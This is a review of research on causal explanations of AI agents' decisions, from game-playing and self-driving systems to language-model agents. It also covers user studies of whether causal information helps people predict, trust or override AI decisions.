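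### Tracing an action to its goal

Many agents learn by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives numerical rewards for good results. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019) drew a causal graph for an agent that plays StarCraft II, a strategy game about building a base and destroying the enemy's. The variables include the numbers of supply depots, barracks and soldiers. Each arrow is tied to an action, so barracks lead to more soldiers only if the agent trains some. The paths end at destroyed enemy units and buildings, which earn the rewards. The researchers chose the arrows by hand, and software estimated their strengths from the agent's games.

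To explain why the agent built a supply depot, the program follows the arrows from that action to the rewards and reports the first and last links. To explain why it did not build barracks, the program works out what would have to be different for barracks to be the better choice. In one example, the agent has one supply depot and would need three. The finished sentence gives only the reason that a depot is "more desirable" because the goal is to destroy more units and buildings. It omits the two depot counts, which an overseer could check.

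A follow-up paper, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), points out a more basic problem. The graph models the game, so it shows why an action would be a good idea but not why the agent chose it. If the agent built depots out of a useless habit, the explanation would be the same. The rewards also shaped the agent's behavior during training, and an agent of this kind does not recalculate them before each move.

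The follow-up therefore fits a small decision tree to the agent's recorded choices. It also trains a neural network to predict which later action the current one makes possible, such as an attack after training soldiers. The explanation keeps only the variables in the tree that lie on the causal path to the rewards. In one example, the tree uses the numbers of soldiers and barracks, but the explanation mentions only the soldiers. This filtering makes the explanation tidier, but it would hide a fault in an agent that relies on an irrelevant variable.

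### A lane change, from question to sentence

A self-driving car is heading straight in the right-hand lane. Another car cuts in front and slows down, apparently to turn right at the next junction. The self-driving car moves to the left lane, and a passenger asks why it didn't just go straight.

The car's planning software, IGP2, predicts where the other cars may go, simulates many possible plans and picks the best. Gyevnar, Tamborski and colleagues (2022), in *A Human-Centric Method for Generating Causal Explanations in Natural Language*, present XAVI, which turns the record of those simulations into a Bayesian network. The arrows run from the other drivers' goals to their paths, then to the car's manoeuvres, and from there to travel time, comfort, collisions and the final outcome. XAVI answers the passenger as follows:

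1. It takes the question in a coded form, with "continue straight" as the alternative. Turning spoken questions into this form is a separate problem, which XAVI does not solve.
2. It calculates the most likely outcome of going straight. In the paper's sample input, the car has a 75% chance of reaching its destination, which becomes "likely".
3. It compares travel time, jolting and the other scores under the two plans, and selects the largest difference. Here, going straight would take longer.
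4. It selects the behaviour of another driver that best fits the car's choices.
5. Grammar rules assemble the sentence. If the car had gone straight, it would have "likely reached the goal slower", because the other car "probably changes right then exits right".

The fourth step compares how often the planner picks each manoeuvre overall (p) with how often it does so when another driver behaves in a certain way (q). The score for that behaviour is

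Σ p log₂(p / q)

summed over the manoeuvres, and the lowest score comes first. Suppose the planner changes lanes in 80% of simulations overall, in 90% of those where the other car turns right, and in 40% of those where it drives on. The scores are 0.06 for turning right and 0.48 for driving on, so the explanation mentions the turn.

When the other driver's behaviour is certain, p and q are identical, so XAVI's score for that vehicle is zero whether or not it mattered. The explanation could therefore omit a broken-down lorry blocking the lane. Gyevnar and colleagues suggest repeating the planning without each vehicle in turn, which would be more reliable but slow.

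XAVI's use of "because" is not always right either. In a second scenario, the car needs to turn right. XAVI's explanation is that if the car had turned left, it would not have reached its goal because another vehicle "likely turns left". The real reason is that a left turn leads down the wrong road. The paper acknowledges that the other vehicle is not directly responsible.

XAVI's explanations are still closer to the decision than the StarCraft explanations, because its network comes from the planner's own simulations. XAVI leaves out some of the planner's workings, and Gyevnar and colleagues do not claim to have proved that it is faithful.

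### Simulating alternative futures

XAVI's successor, CEMA, needs only a program that can simulate what might happen next. In *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues (2023) use CEMA to simulate 100 futures from a moment before the lane change and record whether the car changes lanes in each.

CEMA then looks for two kinds of reason. To find the purpose, it compares average travel time, collisions and other scores between the futures with a lane change and those without. To find outside causes, it fits a simple statistical model that predicts the lane change from what the other vehicles did. CEMA first answers that the lane change will shorten the journey. If the passenger asks why, it adds that the other car will be slower, and then that the other car will brake and turn right.

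In that dialogue, the passenger sees the planned lane change on a screen and asks about it while there is still time to object. In another, the car has already entered a junction without stopping, and the passenger asks whether it could have crashed. CEMA replies that "a collision would not have occurred", since the other vehicle was turning left and had stopped. That certainty comes from the car's own forecasts of other drivers. When Gyevnar and colleagues made these forecasts vaguer, CEMA's ranking of causes barely changed. They count this as robustness, but it also means that a stable explanation does not show that the forecast is good.

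A third system, AXIS, lets a language model choose which simulations to run. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) describes how the model can remove a vehicle or make it do something else, read the result, and repeat before writing an explanation. Removing the lorry would show whether it mattered. In tests of five language models on ten driving scenarios, AXIS made predictions of the car's goal 23% more accurate for four of the models. But another language model made those predictions and judged the explanations, so the tests do not show what a person would learn from them.

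### Graphs of a whole strategy

*CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) draws the arrows automatically. Its main example is MicroRTS, a simple strategy game, for which experts chose the variables, such as the number of units of each type on each side. For each pair of variables, a statistical model estimates how raising one would change the other at the next step, with the remaining variables held fixed. The program draws an arrow if the middle 95% of the estimates are all positive or all negative.

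The global graph summarises many games, and a local graph gives the estimates for one moment. In one local graph, the agent's barracks lead to more long-range units, which lead to fewer enemy heavy units. A few steps later, a long-range unit from the new barracks did destroy an enemy heavy unit.

As in the smoking example, where the dusty trade was missing, these arrows are causal only if no common cause has been left out. They also mostly describe the game, since long-range units may well reduce the enemy's numbers whatever led the agent to build them. The researchers call the graphs surrogates for the agent's behaviour and do not claim to recover its internal reasoning.

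In a test on four games, local graphs predicted the agent's actions with 86% to 91% accuracy, compared with 80% to 94% for an ordinary decision tree. This result does not measure the strategy graph's faithfulness, because the local graphs included the agent's actions as variables, while the strategy graph contains only counts of units.

### What people learned from the explanations

The user studies asked people to predict what would happen next, to rate the explanations, or to report their trust. Results differ enough across these three measures that one cannot be used as a substitute for another.

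| Study | People | Correct predictions | Ratings of the explanations | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madumal and colleagues | 120 | 68%, against 53% with no explanation | More complete, sufficient and satisfying than a simpler kind | No significant difference |
| *Distal Explanations* | 90 | 60% to 81% in three tasks, against 38% to 62% with no explanation | Clearly better than the earlier causal explanations in one task | Not tested |
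| CEMA (Gyevnar and colleagues) | 200 | Not tested | About as good as the best human-written ones | Slightly higher |
| *CausalXRL* | 8 | 8 of 8, against 4 of 8 with other information | Mostly above 4 out of 5 | Above 4 out of 5 |

Madumal and colleagues divided participants into four groups. Everyone watched five clips of the StarCraft agent, and all but the group without explanations could ask why it had or had not done something. All participants then predicted the agent's next action in eight new clips. Those given causal explanations predicted better but did not rate their own understanding significantly higher, so ratings alone would not have shown the improvement.

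In one of the follow-up's tasks, people had to choose their own next move to help the agent build something. With the new explanations, 81% of their choices were right, compared with 50% with the earlier causal explanations and 46% with none. This task is the closest any of these studies comes to an overseer's job. In the other two tasks, where people only predicted the agent's action, the new explanations were not significantly better than the earlier ones.

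The CausalXRL result comes from eight experienced strategy game players, who each answered questions with and without the local graph. Without the graph, they could see a score for each variable's influence and look back through the game. They could not look back when they had the graph. The researchers call the evidence exploratory. One player saw a contradiction in two arrows showing that two variables reduce each other, until someone explained that the arrows meant a trade-off.

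CEMA's effect on trust is hard to interpret. Each participant rated ten explanations drawn at random from a set of 30. People had written 25 of the 30, so most of what participants read did not come from CEMA. Trust was higher among participants who had already read their ten explanations, but nobody had to predict what the car would do or decide whether to stop it, so the study cannot show whether the extra trust was deserved.

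An overseer who correctly predicts an agent's next action may still not realise that it is a mistake. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds that agents often take hundreds or thousands of actions, so explanations of single actions may not reveal what the agent is trying to achieve. It recommends also testing whether people can identify the agent's goal.

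### Explaining by purpose

People readily explain a car's behaviour by its purpose. Gyevnar, Droop and colleagues (2025), in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, asked 54 people to describe and explain what a car did in short animations. The animations covered 14 scenarios, such as stopping for pedestrians or merging behind a truck. Even when asked only to describe the car's actions, participants included a purpose in 38% of their answers, for example that it waited "for pedestrians to cross".

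Another 382 people then rated the explanations. They gave higher ratings to explanations that seemed to refer more to the car's goals or intentions, and this predicted the ratings better than references to other drivers, the road or traffic laws did. Explanations scored slightly lower when people had been asked what changes would make the car act differently, which leads to answers such as "If there had been no pedestrians, the car would not have stopped." The study was not designed to test counterfactuals that convey a purpose, such as "If the car had not stopped, it would have hit them."

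Half the writers thought the car they were explaining was self-driving, and the other half thought it was an ordinary car. This made no detectable difference to the ratings or to how much purpose raters saw in the explanations.

An explanation that gives a purpose is useful to an overseer when the purpose corresponds to something in the system. IGP2 scores travel time, so "to arrive sooner" describes part of its calculation. If the system is a neural network, the same phrase may be only a guess. The phrase would fit almost any overtaking manoeuvre, including a dangerous one, so the overseer also needs to know what the system predicted about the risks.

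People can also infer the wrong purpose from an explanation. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) asked people to identify which of four goals a game-playing agent had, such as surviving, eating dots or losing a life. With explanations based on similar recorded examples, they were right 53% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. With SARFA, a method that highlights the parts of the screen relevant to a move, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals.

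### Actions of language-model agents

Language-model agents now issue refunds, cancel orders and change code, often over dozens of steps. When an agent fails, another language model can easily write a convincing account of what went wrong. One way to test that account is to rerun the task with a single action changed.

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tests diagnoses of an agent's failures in a simulated online shop. A language model reads the record of a failed task, picks one step and proposes a replacement action. Software then restores the shop to its state just before that step, carries out the replacement and lets the original agent continue. It does this five times with the replacement and five times with the agent's original action. The score is the success rate with the replacement minus the success rate with the original, so successes that would have happened anyway don't raise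 it.

In one task, an agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries, but failed because its email was missing or incomplete. Most models rewrote the email at step 43, and seven of these rewrites raised the success rate from one in five to five in five. Two other models had the agent look up an order at step 34, which raised the rate from none to three in five. One model changed a refund at step 42, which lowered the rate from three in five to none. A reader with only the written diagnoses would have had trouble telling the harmful change from the others.

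Grok 4.7 did best of 13 models on 62 failures, raising the success rate by 51 points, although its lead over the others was not statistically reliable. Agreement between models was a poor guide to how well they repaired the failures. GPT-6 Astra most often chose the step that the other models favoured, but ranked eighth at repair.

The test also compares explaining a failure with preventing one. In a second version, a model watched each task unfold without knowing whether it would fail, and could replace one action, just before a step that could not be undone, such as a refund. GPT-6.1 Sol raised the success rate on the failing tasks by 45 points when it diagnosed them afterwards but by only 31 when it supervised them live. As a live supervisor, it tended to step in early and tell the agent to read something, so the agent could still make the same mistake later. Three other models showed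 no significant gap. All the overseers were language models, so the size of the gap may differ for people.

A successful repair shows where the outcome could have changed, which may not be where the problem began. It does not explain why the agent chose the original action, because the test replaces that action without changing what caused it. *CausalFlow* (2026) also changes individual steps to find causes, but its test is less direct on three of its benchmarks, where it uses a language model for "predictive re-execution". The counterfactual result in those cases may be the model's guess.

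Rerunning a task does not quite show what would have happened in the original run either, because chance events may turn out differently. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone, 2026) addresses this problem for users who wonder whether they should have worded a request differently. Its method follows the standard three-step procedure for counterfactuals and produces a set of possible outcomes that contains the true one with a guaranteed high probability. The paper demonstrates the method on wireless network control.

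The method also has to preserve the meaning of the agent's choice rather than its text. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) considers an agent that picks from numbered options. Suppose it picked option 2, the cautious choice, and someone asks what it would have done if a lion were approaching and option 2 were the brave choice. A method that tracks the answer's text would make option 2 more likely again, whereas the paper's method tracks its meaning and makes the cautious options more likely.

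To find out what caused an action, an investigator has to change what the agent had read and see whether it still acts the same way. If a shop's agent refunds too little and blames an outdated policy document, the investigator could remove the document and rerun that step several times. If the refund stays the same, the document didn't cause the error, and the agent's explanation was plausible but wrong.

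## How causal information changes people's own decisions

The tests described so far mostly measured whether people understood an explanation or could predict what a program would do. An overseer who overrides a decision also has to make a better one, and knowing the causes does not guarantee that. In studies without any AI recommendation, psychologists gave some people causal information about an everyday problem and compared their choices with those of people who had none.

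### Weight, diabetes and retirement

In *How causal information affects decisions*, Zheng, Marsh and colleagues (2020) ran four online experiments with members of the US public. In the first, 1,718 people read about Jane, a new student who wants to avoid gaining weight, and chose the one thing she should do. A third of them saw only the question. Another third also read a short text about what affects body weight, and the rest saw the same information as a diagram with a plus or minus on each arrow. The researchers counted a healthy diet as the correct answer because it is the most direct cause.

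| Advice to Jane | No information | Causal text | Causal diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintain a healthy diet (correct) | 88.8% | 82.7% | 80.1% |
| Go for a 30-minute walk every weekend | 9.1% | 14.5% | 14.5% |
| Avoid hanging out with friends | 0.9% | 1.9% | 4.4% |
| Watch less TV | 1.2% | 0.9% | 1.0% |

Both the text and the diagram led to fewer correct answers, and the difference between the two was not statistically significant. Most of the extra mistakes came from people choosing the weekend walk. Exercise affects weight, as the diagram showed, but one walk a week is less than the amount shown there. Avoiding friends also matched an indirect cause in the diagram. An arrow marked with a plus shows that a factor helps, but not whether a particular amount will help enough.

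The second experiment was about Bob, who has type 2 diabetes, wants to avoid insulin injections and usually meets his friends for hamburgers. The best answer was to have a chicken salad instead and suggest a bike ride with his friends, which covers both diet and exercise. Among the 559 participants without the disease, a simple diagram raised the share of correct answers from 69.9% to 86.6%.

Among participants with type 2 diabetes, the share who answered correctly was 61.5% (8 of 13) without the diagram and 50.0% (5 of 10) with it. The difference was not significant (p = 0.69), and one more correct answer in the diagram group would have nearly erased it. Zheng and colleagues nevertheless write in their abstract that people with experience "do worse". Among participants who saw the diagram, those with diabetes did do worse than those without diabetes, but the data do not show that the diagram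 caused this.

Zheng and colleagues then put both questions to new participants and asked how confident they were. The diabetes figures below cover only people with no experience of the disease.

| | Correct | Very confident |
|---|---|---|
| Weight, no information | 89.1% | 82.6% |
| Weight, diagram | 77.4% | 69.5% |
| Diabetes, no information | 66.9% | 41.7% |
| Diabetes, diagram | 86.6% | 68.8% |

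On the weight question, people who saw the diagram were less accurate and less confident, so some of their doubt was justified. But many of those who answered wrongly did not feel unsure. Among very confident participants, 8.5% were wrong without the diagram and 18.2% were wrong with it. The share of all participants who were both very confident and wrong rose from 7% to about 13%. If an organisation asked for a second opinion only when an overseer felt unsure, it could miss more mistakes with this kind of diagram.

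In one question in the fourth experiment, people advised James, who is close to retirement and mainly wants to reduce the risk to his savings. The correct advice was to sell some of his shares and keep the money in a savings account. Without causal information, 70.3% of people gave this advice, compared with 58.0% with causal information. Experience of managing a retirement plan made no detectable difference.

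Results were less clear for a new question about preventing diabetes. Among people without the disease, 68.9% answered correctly with no causal information, 74.7% with a diagram and 56.8% with text, and the gain from the diagram was not significant. All 7 people with type 2 diabetes who had no causal information answered correctly, compared with 5 of the 12 who had some. Zheng and colleagues call that comparison exploratory. Their evidence on whether causal information harms people with diabetes comes from only 42 people across two experiments.

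The same participants also answered questions about invented systems, such as aliens that plant thoughts in each other's minds. They got about 80% of these right, compared with 57.5% with text and 65.2% with a diagram on the two real topics. Zheng and colleagues conclude that people can use causal information but have trouble combining it with what they already know. That is plausible, but the invented questions may have been easier. In one, a red switch and a green switch each speed up a conveyor belt, and participants had to say how to make it run as fast as possible.

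### Showing only what the decision needs

A later series of experiments by the same research group tested whether people do better with less information. It covered weight and 12 other topics, such as buying a house and lowering a tax bill. The full diagrams showed many causes of the outcome, while the simple ones showed only the causes connected with the correct answer. Some participants saw the full diagram with those causes highlighted in orange, and others saw the simple diagram with two factors added.

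| Share of correct answers | No diagram | Full diagram | Simple diagram | Full diagram with highlighting | Simple diagram plus two factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight, 263 people | 68% | 68% | 84% | – | – |
| 12 topics, 300 people | 59% | 60% | 73% | – | – |
| 12 topics, 300 people | 66% | 65% | – | 81% | – |
| 12 topics, 400 people | 54% | 59% | 75% | – | 63% |

Simple and highlighted diagrams helped considerably. Adding two factors to a simple diagram removed most of the benefit, and the rest was not statistically significant. Full diagrams made no significant difference compared with no diagram, so causal information about a familiar subject does not always make decisions worse.

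In a final experiment, 800 people chose how much information they wanted on each topic. They asked for the simple diagram 42% of the time and were then right in 80% of cases. They declined any information 21% of the time and were then right in 65% of cases, despite being slightly more confident on average. With two extra factors, accuracy was only 3 percentage points lower this time, which was not a significant difference. These comparisons are weaker than the earlier ones because people who want a diagram may differ from people who do not.

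The way the simple diagrams were designed could also explain the gains from them. The designers chose which causes to show by starting from the answer they counted as correct, so someone who knew nothing about the subject could do well by picking the option that looked most like the diagram.

One question suggests that diagrams steer people in this way. In it, Daniel wants to lose weight, and his diagram shows that food advertising affects diet, which affects weight. He could add vegetables to his weekend recipes, which changes his diet directly, or fast-forward through TV commercials. Significantly fewer people recommended the vegetables with the simple diagram than with the full diagram or none, and skipping the commercials became much more popular. The researchers did not consider either answer wrong, so the diagram changed people's advice without clearly improving it.

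A developer who writes explanations for overseers cannot start from the right answer, because the overseer's job is to find out whether the program's answer is right. A diagram showing only the causes that support a wrong decision would presumably steer people toward it as effectively as a similar diagram would steer them toward a right one.

A safer rule is to show the facts that could change the decision in either direction. For the smoker with a positive X-ray, the explanation should mention that her file does not record whether she is short of breath, because knowing this could reverse the decision to scan her. It can leave out pollution, which causes cancer but could not change the decision in her case. The program can work out which facts could change the decision without knowing whether she has cancer. The experiments did not test diagrams chosen by this rule.

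### Why causal information might make decisions worse

One possible reason is that causal information conflicts with what people already believe. Kleinberg, Leone and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of this in *Causal information changes how we reason* by asking 337 people to explain their choices in their own words. Each person answered four questions about weight, retirement and diabetes. For each question, they were randomly assigned to see causal text, a diagram or neither. They answered correctly 61.6% of the time with no information, 53.5% with text and 50.1% with a diagram.

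People who had causal information mentioned their own knowledge and experience less often. Among people without it, those who drew on their knowledge, their experience or how practical an option was gave more correct answers than those who didn't. Among people given a diagram, none of these predicted a correct answer.

Participants also said how well the information matched their beliefs. Among those who read the text, people who reported a partial match did worse, and people who reported no match at all did better. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that people can ignore information they reject completely, but have to reconcile it with their own beliefs when the two partly match. Neither pattern was significant among people who saw diagrams. In that group, those who said they had relied only on the information provided did best.

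This evidence is suggestive at most. People described the match after choosing an answer, so their choice may have influenced their description. Kleinberg and colleagues did not check whether anyone's beliefs were correct, and they call the study exploratory.

The conflict theory predicts that a diagram will reduce accuracy less when people have fewer beliefs to get in the way. The retirement question in Zheng and colleagues' fourth experiment showed the opposite pattern. People who thought they knew less about finance than others their age should have had the fewest such beliefs, but their accuracy fell from 80.6% with no information to 51.6% with a diagram. Among people who thought they knew more, it fell only from 66.7% to 62.2%. These groups were small, and the difference between them was not statistically reliable.

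People's ratings of their own knowledge were also almost unrelated to their quiz scores, so asking people how much they know is a poor way to decide who needs an explanation. Asking them before they make a decision might still help them decide well. In Kleinberg and Marsh's *Tell me something I don't know* (2020), people made more accurate decisions about diabetes if they had first assessed their knowledge of it. But Zheng and colleagues compared people who had and had not rated their knowledge and found no significant effect.

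Another theory is that people cannot tell which parts of the information matter. Highlighting improves people's answers without removing anything that could conflict with their beliefs, which supports this theory. But highlighting also points to the correct answer, so it would probably help whatever the problem was. The theory also doesn't easily explain why people did about as well with the full diagrams as with no diagram, since the full diagrams contained far more distractions than the diagram about Jane.

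Zheng and colleagues found no sign of a simpler explanation, that people with experience ignore the information. Experienced people spent about as long on the page as others. How well people do unaided can't fully explain the results either. Without information, accuracy was about 70% on both the retirement question and the one about Bob, but causal information lowered accuracy on the retirement question and raised it on the one about Bob.

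Some of the decline may come from how the researchers defined a correct answer. One participant in the 2025 study wrote that keeping to a healthy diet is "the hardest thing to do" and that adding exercise is easier. This is a sensible point, since Jane would benefit little from a diet she gave up after a week.

Another question in that study is about Robert, who has high blood pressure and wants to reduce his risk of diabetes. The researchers counted taking blood pressure medication as a correct answer, reasoning that high blood pressure puts him at risk. But a risk factor can predict a disease even if treating it does not prevent the disease. Nicotine-stained fingers, for example, predict lung cancer, but cleaning them does not prevent it. The recommendation needs evidence that the medication lowers the risk of diabetes.

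The researchers marked every group's answers in the same way, so a questionable answer key cannot by itself create a difference between groups. But if causal information moves people from one reasonable answer to another, their scores may fall even though their decisions are no worse. This objection is weakest for the retirement question, because James's main goal is to reduce risk, and moving money from shares into savings does that better than any of the alternatives. The fall of 12 percentage points on that question is therefore the best evidence that causal information made people's decisions worse and not merely different.

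### How much this says about trained overseers

Unlike professional overseers, participants in these experiments advised imaginary people, had nothing at stake and got no feedback. They received general guidance about a subject, whereas an overseer would normally see an explanation of a particular case. An overseer also handles many cases and can learn from them how to use the explanations.

Training people to read diagrams may not be enough. In a pilot with 108 people, Zheng and colleagues found that more detailed instructions on what the diagrams meant did not affect accuracy. Knowledge of the subject is more promising. People who scored higher on the finance quiz gave better answers to the retirement question overall, so an overseer trained in the subject may be more accurate to begin with. But there was no sign that this knowledge protected people from the effect of causal information.

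Experts may also stick to their own plans, as the clinicians in Kyrimi and colleagues' trial did. If overseers do the same, explanations will neither improve nor harm their decisions.

The lay results are therefore a poor guide to the size of any effect on overseers. Still, researchers have good reason to include a group that gets no explanation whenever they test an explanation on overseers. Without that group, a developer might assume that accurate causal information can do no harm, and would have no way to find out if it did.

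### Building a network instead of reading about one

Causal models helped people much more in two trials of BARD, an online tool for building Bayesian networks. A US intelligence research agency funded its development to help analysts weigh evidence and write reports. In *BARD* (2020), Nicholson, Korb and colleagues describe how users list the variables, draw arrows between them, enter the probabilities and try out scenarios. The tool then generates an English explanation of the network that covers its causal structure, the reliability of the sources, the effect of each piece of evidence and the final probabilities. Users can copy or adapt this text for their reports.

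In one training problem, Sam is a swimmer, and 1% of swimmers take steroids. A test is positive for 95% of athletes who take them and 2% of those who do not. Sam's first sample is positive, which raises the probability that she took steroids from 1% to 32%. Her second sample is also positive, which raises it to 96%. Then her doctor confirms that she takes a medicine that can trigger a positive result, and the probability falls to 49%, which is another case of explaining away. Many people find it hard to adjust their estimates correctly in such cases, but the network does so automatically.

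Cruz, Connor Desai and colleagues (2020), in *Widening Access to Bayesian Problem Solving*, tested a version of the tool for individuals on 59 people. Participants had up to two and a half hours for each of three problems. One group used the tool, and the other wrote in blank documents after general training in reasoning with probabilities. Independent raters gave the tool group's reports 48% of the available marks, compared with 32% for the other group's. On the questions explicitly asked in the problems, the figures were 48% and 20%.

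In *Individuals vs. BARD*, Korb, Nyberg and colleagues (2020) tested the full version over five weeks. They started with 25 teams of six to nine people using BARD and 58 individuals using Google's office software. They also taught the individuals pen-and-paper methods for calculating probabilities. About half the participants in each condition dropped out, but most teams kept enough members to continue.

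| Average share of available marks | Individuals | Teams with BARD |
|---|---|---|
| Smoking and cancer | 27% | 57% |
| Kernel error, part 1 | 23% | 47% |
| Kernel error, part 2 | 18% | 62% |
| Cyberattack, part 1 | 10% | 23% |
| Cyberattack, part 2 | 19% | 34% |

The teams did far better on every problem, but the automatic explanations may have contributed little to this. The teams also had colleagues to discuss the problem with, software that did the calculations, different training, and a report template that reminded them what to include. Korb and colleagues write that the explanation tool "apparently" had limited effect, but they did not measure its contribution. Nicholson and colleagues also had not tested whether the explanations improved people's solutions.

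The trial with individuals shows that teamwork cannot account for all of the benefit. It does not separate the effects of the other advantages, and the group with the tool had up to three and a half hours for training, compared with one and a half for the other group. The advantage over the comparison group was about twice as large in the team trial, but this was because the comparison group was weaker. The teams with the tool earned a smaller share of the marks than the individuals with the tool. The larger gap is therefore little evidence about teamwork, although Korb and colleagues take it as some evidence that working in teams helps.

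The marking may also have favoured BARD. Raters gave marks for specific observations, such as that one source is more reliable than another. A writer could earn these marks without understanding why the observation matters, because a template can prompt it and the generated text can supply it. The explicit questions are a better test because they required a correct answer, and BARD's advantage on them was larger. Raters could also tell the two kinds of report apart by their format, but when Korb and colleagues disguised some reports as the other kind, they found no detectable effect on the marks.

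The problems were also well suited to a Bayesian network because they stated all the necessary probabilities, so anyone who built the network correctly would get the right figures. In the questions about Jane and James, by contrast, people had to judge for themselves how a general cause applied to a specific option. An overseer usually has to make that judgment too, and works with a network that somebody else built and that may be wrong.

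The BARD trials are therefore good evidence that people with a few hours of training can build a small network and use it to reason better about uncertain evidence. To find out what the explanations add, researchers would have to give two groups the same tool, training and template, and switch off the explanations for one.

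## Whether explanations help people catch wrong AI decisions

The people who used BARD worked out their own answers, whereas an overseer usually has to judge whether a program's decision is right. Since people's overall accuracy can rise even as they accept more of the AI's errors, the most useful experiments separate the cases where the AI was right from those where it was wrong.

### Causal and counterfactual wording

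A program can explain a decision with "because" or with "if". *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) compared the two using SafeLimit, a simulated app that judges whether somebody has drunk too much to drive legally. The app applies a standard formula to the person's sex and weight, how much alcohol they drank, how long they spent drinking and whether their stomach was full.

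The 127 participants guessed the app's decision in each of 40 cases and then saw the answer. One group also read a causal explanation, such as "John is over the limit because he drank 4 units." Another read a counterfactual one, such as "If John had drunk 3 units, he would have been under the limit." The third group read only that John was over the limit. Everyone then predicted the app's decisions in 40 new cases, without answers or explanations.

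| | No explanation | Causal | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions, all 80 cases | 59.0% | 61.4% | 63.6% |
| Satisfaction with the explanations (out of 40) | 25.9 | 22.8 | 27.8 |
| Trust in the app (out of 40) | 23.1 | 20.2 | 26.2 |

The counterfactual group predicted the app's decisions significantly more accurately than the group without explanations. The causal group's accuracy was between the two and did not differ significantly from either. The causal group also gave significantly lower ratings than the counterfactual group on both scales.

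Warren and colleagues suggest that the difference in ratings may come from extra information in the counterfactual sentence, so the wording may not be the main reason. The counterfactual sentence adds that 3 units would have been few enough, whereas the causal one repeats a number that participants could already see.

A later series of four experiments from the same research group used explanations without numbers, such as that someone was under the limit "because she drank few units", or would have been over it "if she had drunk more units". Some participants used SafeLimit, and others used a made-up app that judged whether chemicals were safe to handle. The chemical app followed the same logic, but its inputs had unfamiliar technical names. Participants rated the explanations in 16 cases and then judged 16 new cases without seeing the app's decisions.

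| People | App's decisions | Participants' task | Agreed with the app: alcohol | Agreed with the app: chemicals | Effect of wording on agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 177 | All right | Predict the app's decision | 66% | 56% | None detected |
| 173 | All right | Make their own decision | 63% | 57% | Counterfactual better |
| 184 | All wrong | Predict the app's decision | 42% | 52% | None detected |
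| 186 | All wrong | Make their own decision | 43% | 53% | None detected |

Someone guessing the app's decisions would be right 50% of the time. In the first experiment, people found counterfactual explanations more helpful than causal ones but predicted the app's decisions no more accurately with them.

In the second, participants imagined that each case described them and decided whether they would drive or handle the chemical. Counterfactual explanations led to slightly better decisions overall, but they worked better only when the app's answer was "safe". Causal explanations worked better when it was "unsafe". In both situations, the more effective explanation mentioned the bad outcome, such as being over the limit, so mentioning the danger may matter more than whether the explanation uses "if" or "because".

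In the last two experiments, the researchers reversed every decision and its reason, so that someone might be judged over the limit because she drank few units. People who judged the alcohol cases themselves agreed with the reversed app in 43% of cases, so they were right by the real formula in the other 57%. They also rated the app's explanations much less helpful than people with the chemical app rated theirs. The participants who judged chemicals had no knowledge to check the app's reasons against, and they agreed with it about half the time.

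These experiments tested causal wording with an AI that made wrong decisions, but they differ from oversight. Participants could no longer see the app's decisions when they made their own, so they had nothing to override. The app was wrong every time, whereas an overseer has to find a few errors among many sound decisions. The reversed reasons made the errors easy to spot. In the clinic, by contrast, "her risk is high because her X-ray was positive" makes medical sense even when a clerk has entered the X-ray result by mistake. Every participant read explanations, so the results do not show whether people would have done better or worse without them.

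*AI Knows Best?* (2025), a paper on decisions about tutoring, reports that earlier research found causal explanations helped people recognise when an AI was wrong. Studies of other kinds of explanation have mostly been less encouraging.

### More acceptance, right or wrong

In most experiments where people accept or reject an AI's decision, the explanation is a list of influential factors, a highlighted passage or a paragraph from a language model, so their results apply to explanations of causal models only by analogy.

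*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested an AI that draws on more than one kind of input and gives either one combined recommendation or a separate one for each input. Adding a plain-language explanation raised the share of cases in which people followed right advice or overrode wrong advice by 2.1 percentage points with combined recommendations and 3.8 with separate ones.

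The explanations' effect on how often people accepted the AI's advice did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice (p = 0.39), and the paper warns against reading the gain in accuracy as better judgement. Schoeffer and colleagues showed that accuracy can rise simply because people accept more recommendations from an AI that is usually right.

The explanations did not measurably reduce how often people overrode wrong advice, so the experiment is not clear evidence of harm either. Splitting the advice by input did cause a measurable drop.

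In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to judge whether a student would pass a course or whether somebody's income was above a threshold. GPT-4o predicted each case and was right about two-thirds of the time for students and three-quarters of the time for incomes. A quarter of the participants saw only the prediction. The others also read a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation by GPT-4o.

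Accuracy did not differ detectably between the four groups (p = 0.44), although Marusich and colleagues had expected more persuasive explanations to make people less accurate. People followed the AI more often when they read explanations, and this increase was clearest for the neutral ones. The extremely persuasive explanations had less effect on how often people followed the AI, perhaps because readers found them unconvincing. They also slowed people's decisions.

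An exploratory analysis split the results by whether GPT-4o was right. People who saw only the prediction were fairly good at telling right predictions from wrong ones. Explanations raised acceptance of wrong predictions at least as much as acceptance of right ones, even though participants learned the correct answer after every decision.

GPT-4o also had instructions to give its verdict before explaining it. A language model that does this can justify a wrong verdict as easily as a right one. A developer can rule out invented reasons by tying the explanation of a causal model to the calculation behind the decision. But if that calculation used a wrong entry or a wrong arrow, the explanation would still be a coherent account of a wrong decision.

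Explanations may also affect how sure people feel. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered difficult questions first alone, then after seeing the AI's answer, and then after seeing its explanation. They were right 37.0%, 49.8% and 48.8% of the time, respectively, while their confidence increased. The reported statistics imply a sample of only about 27 people.

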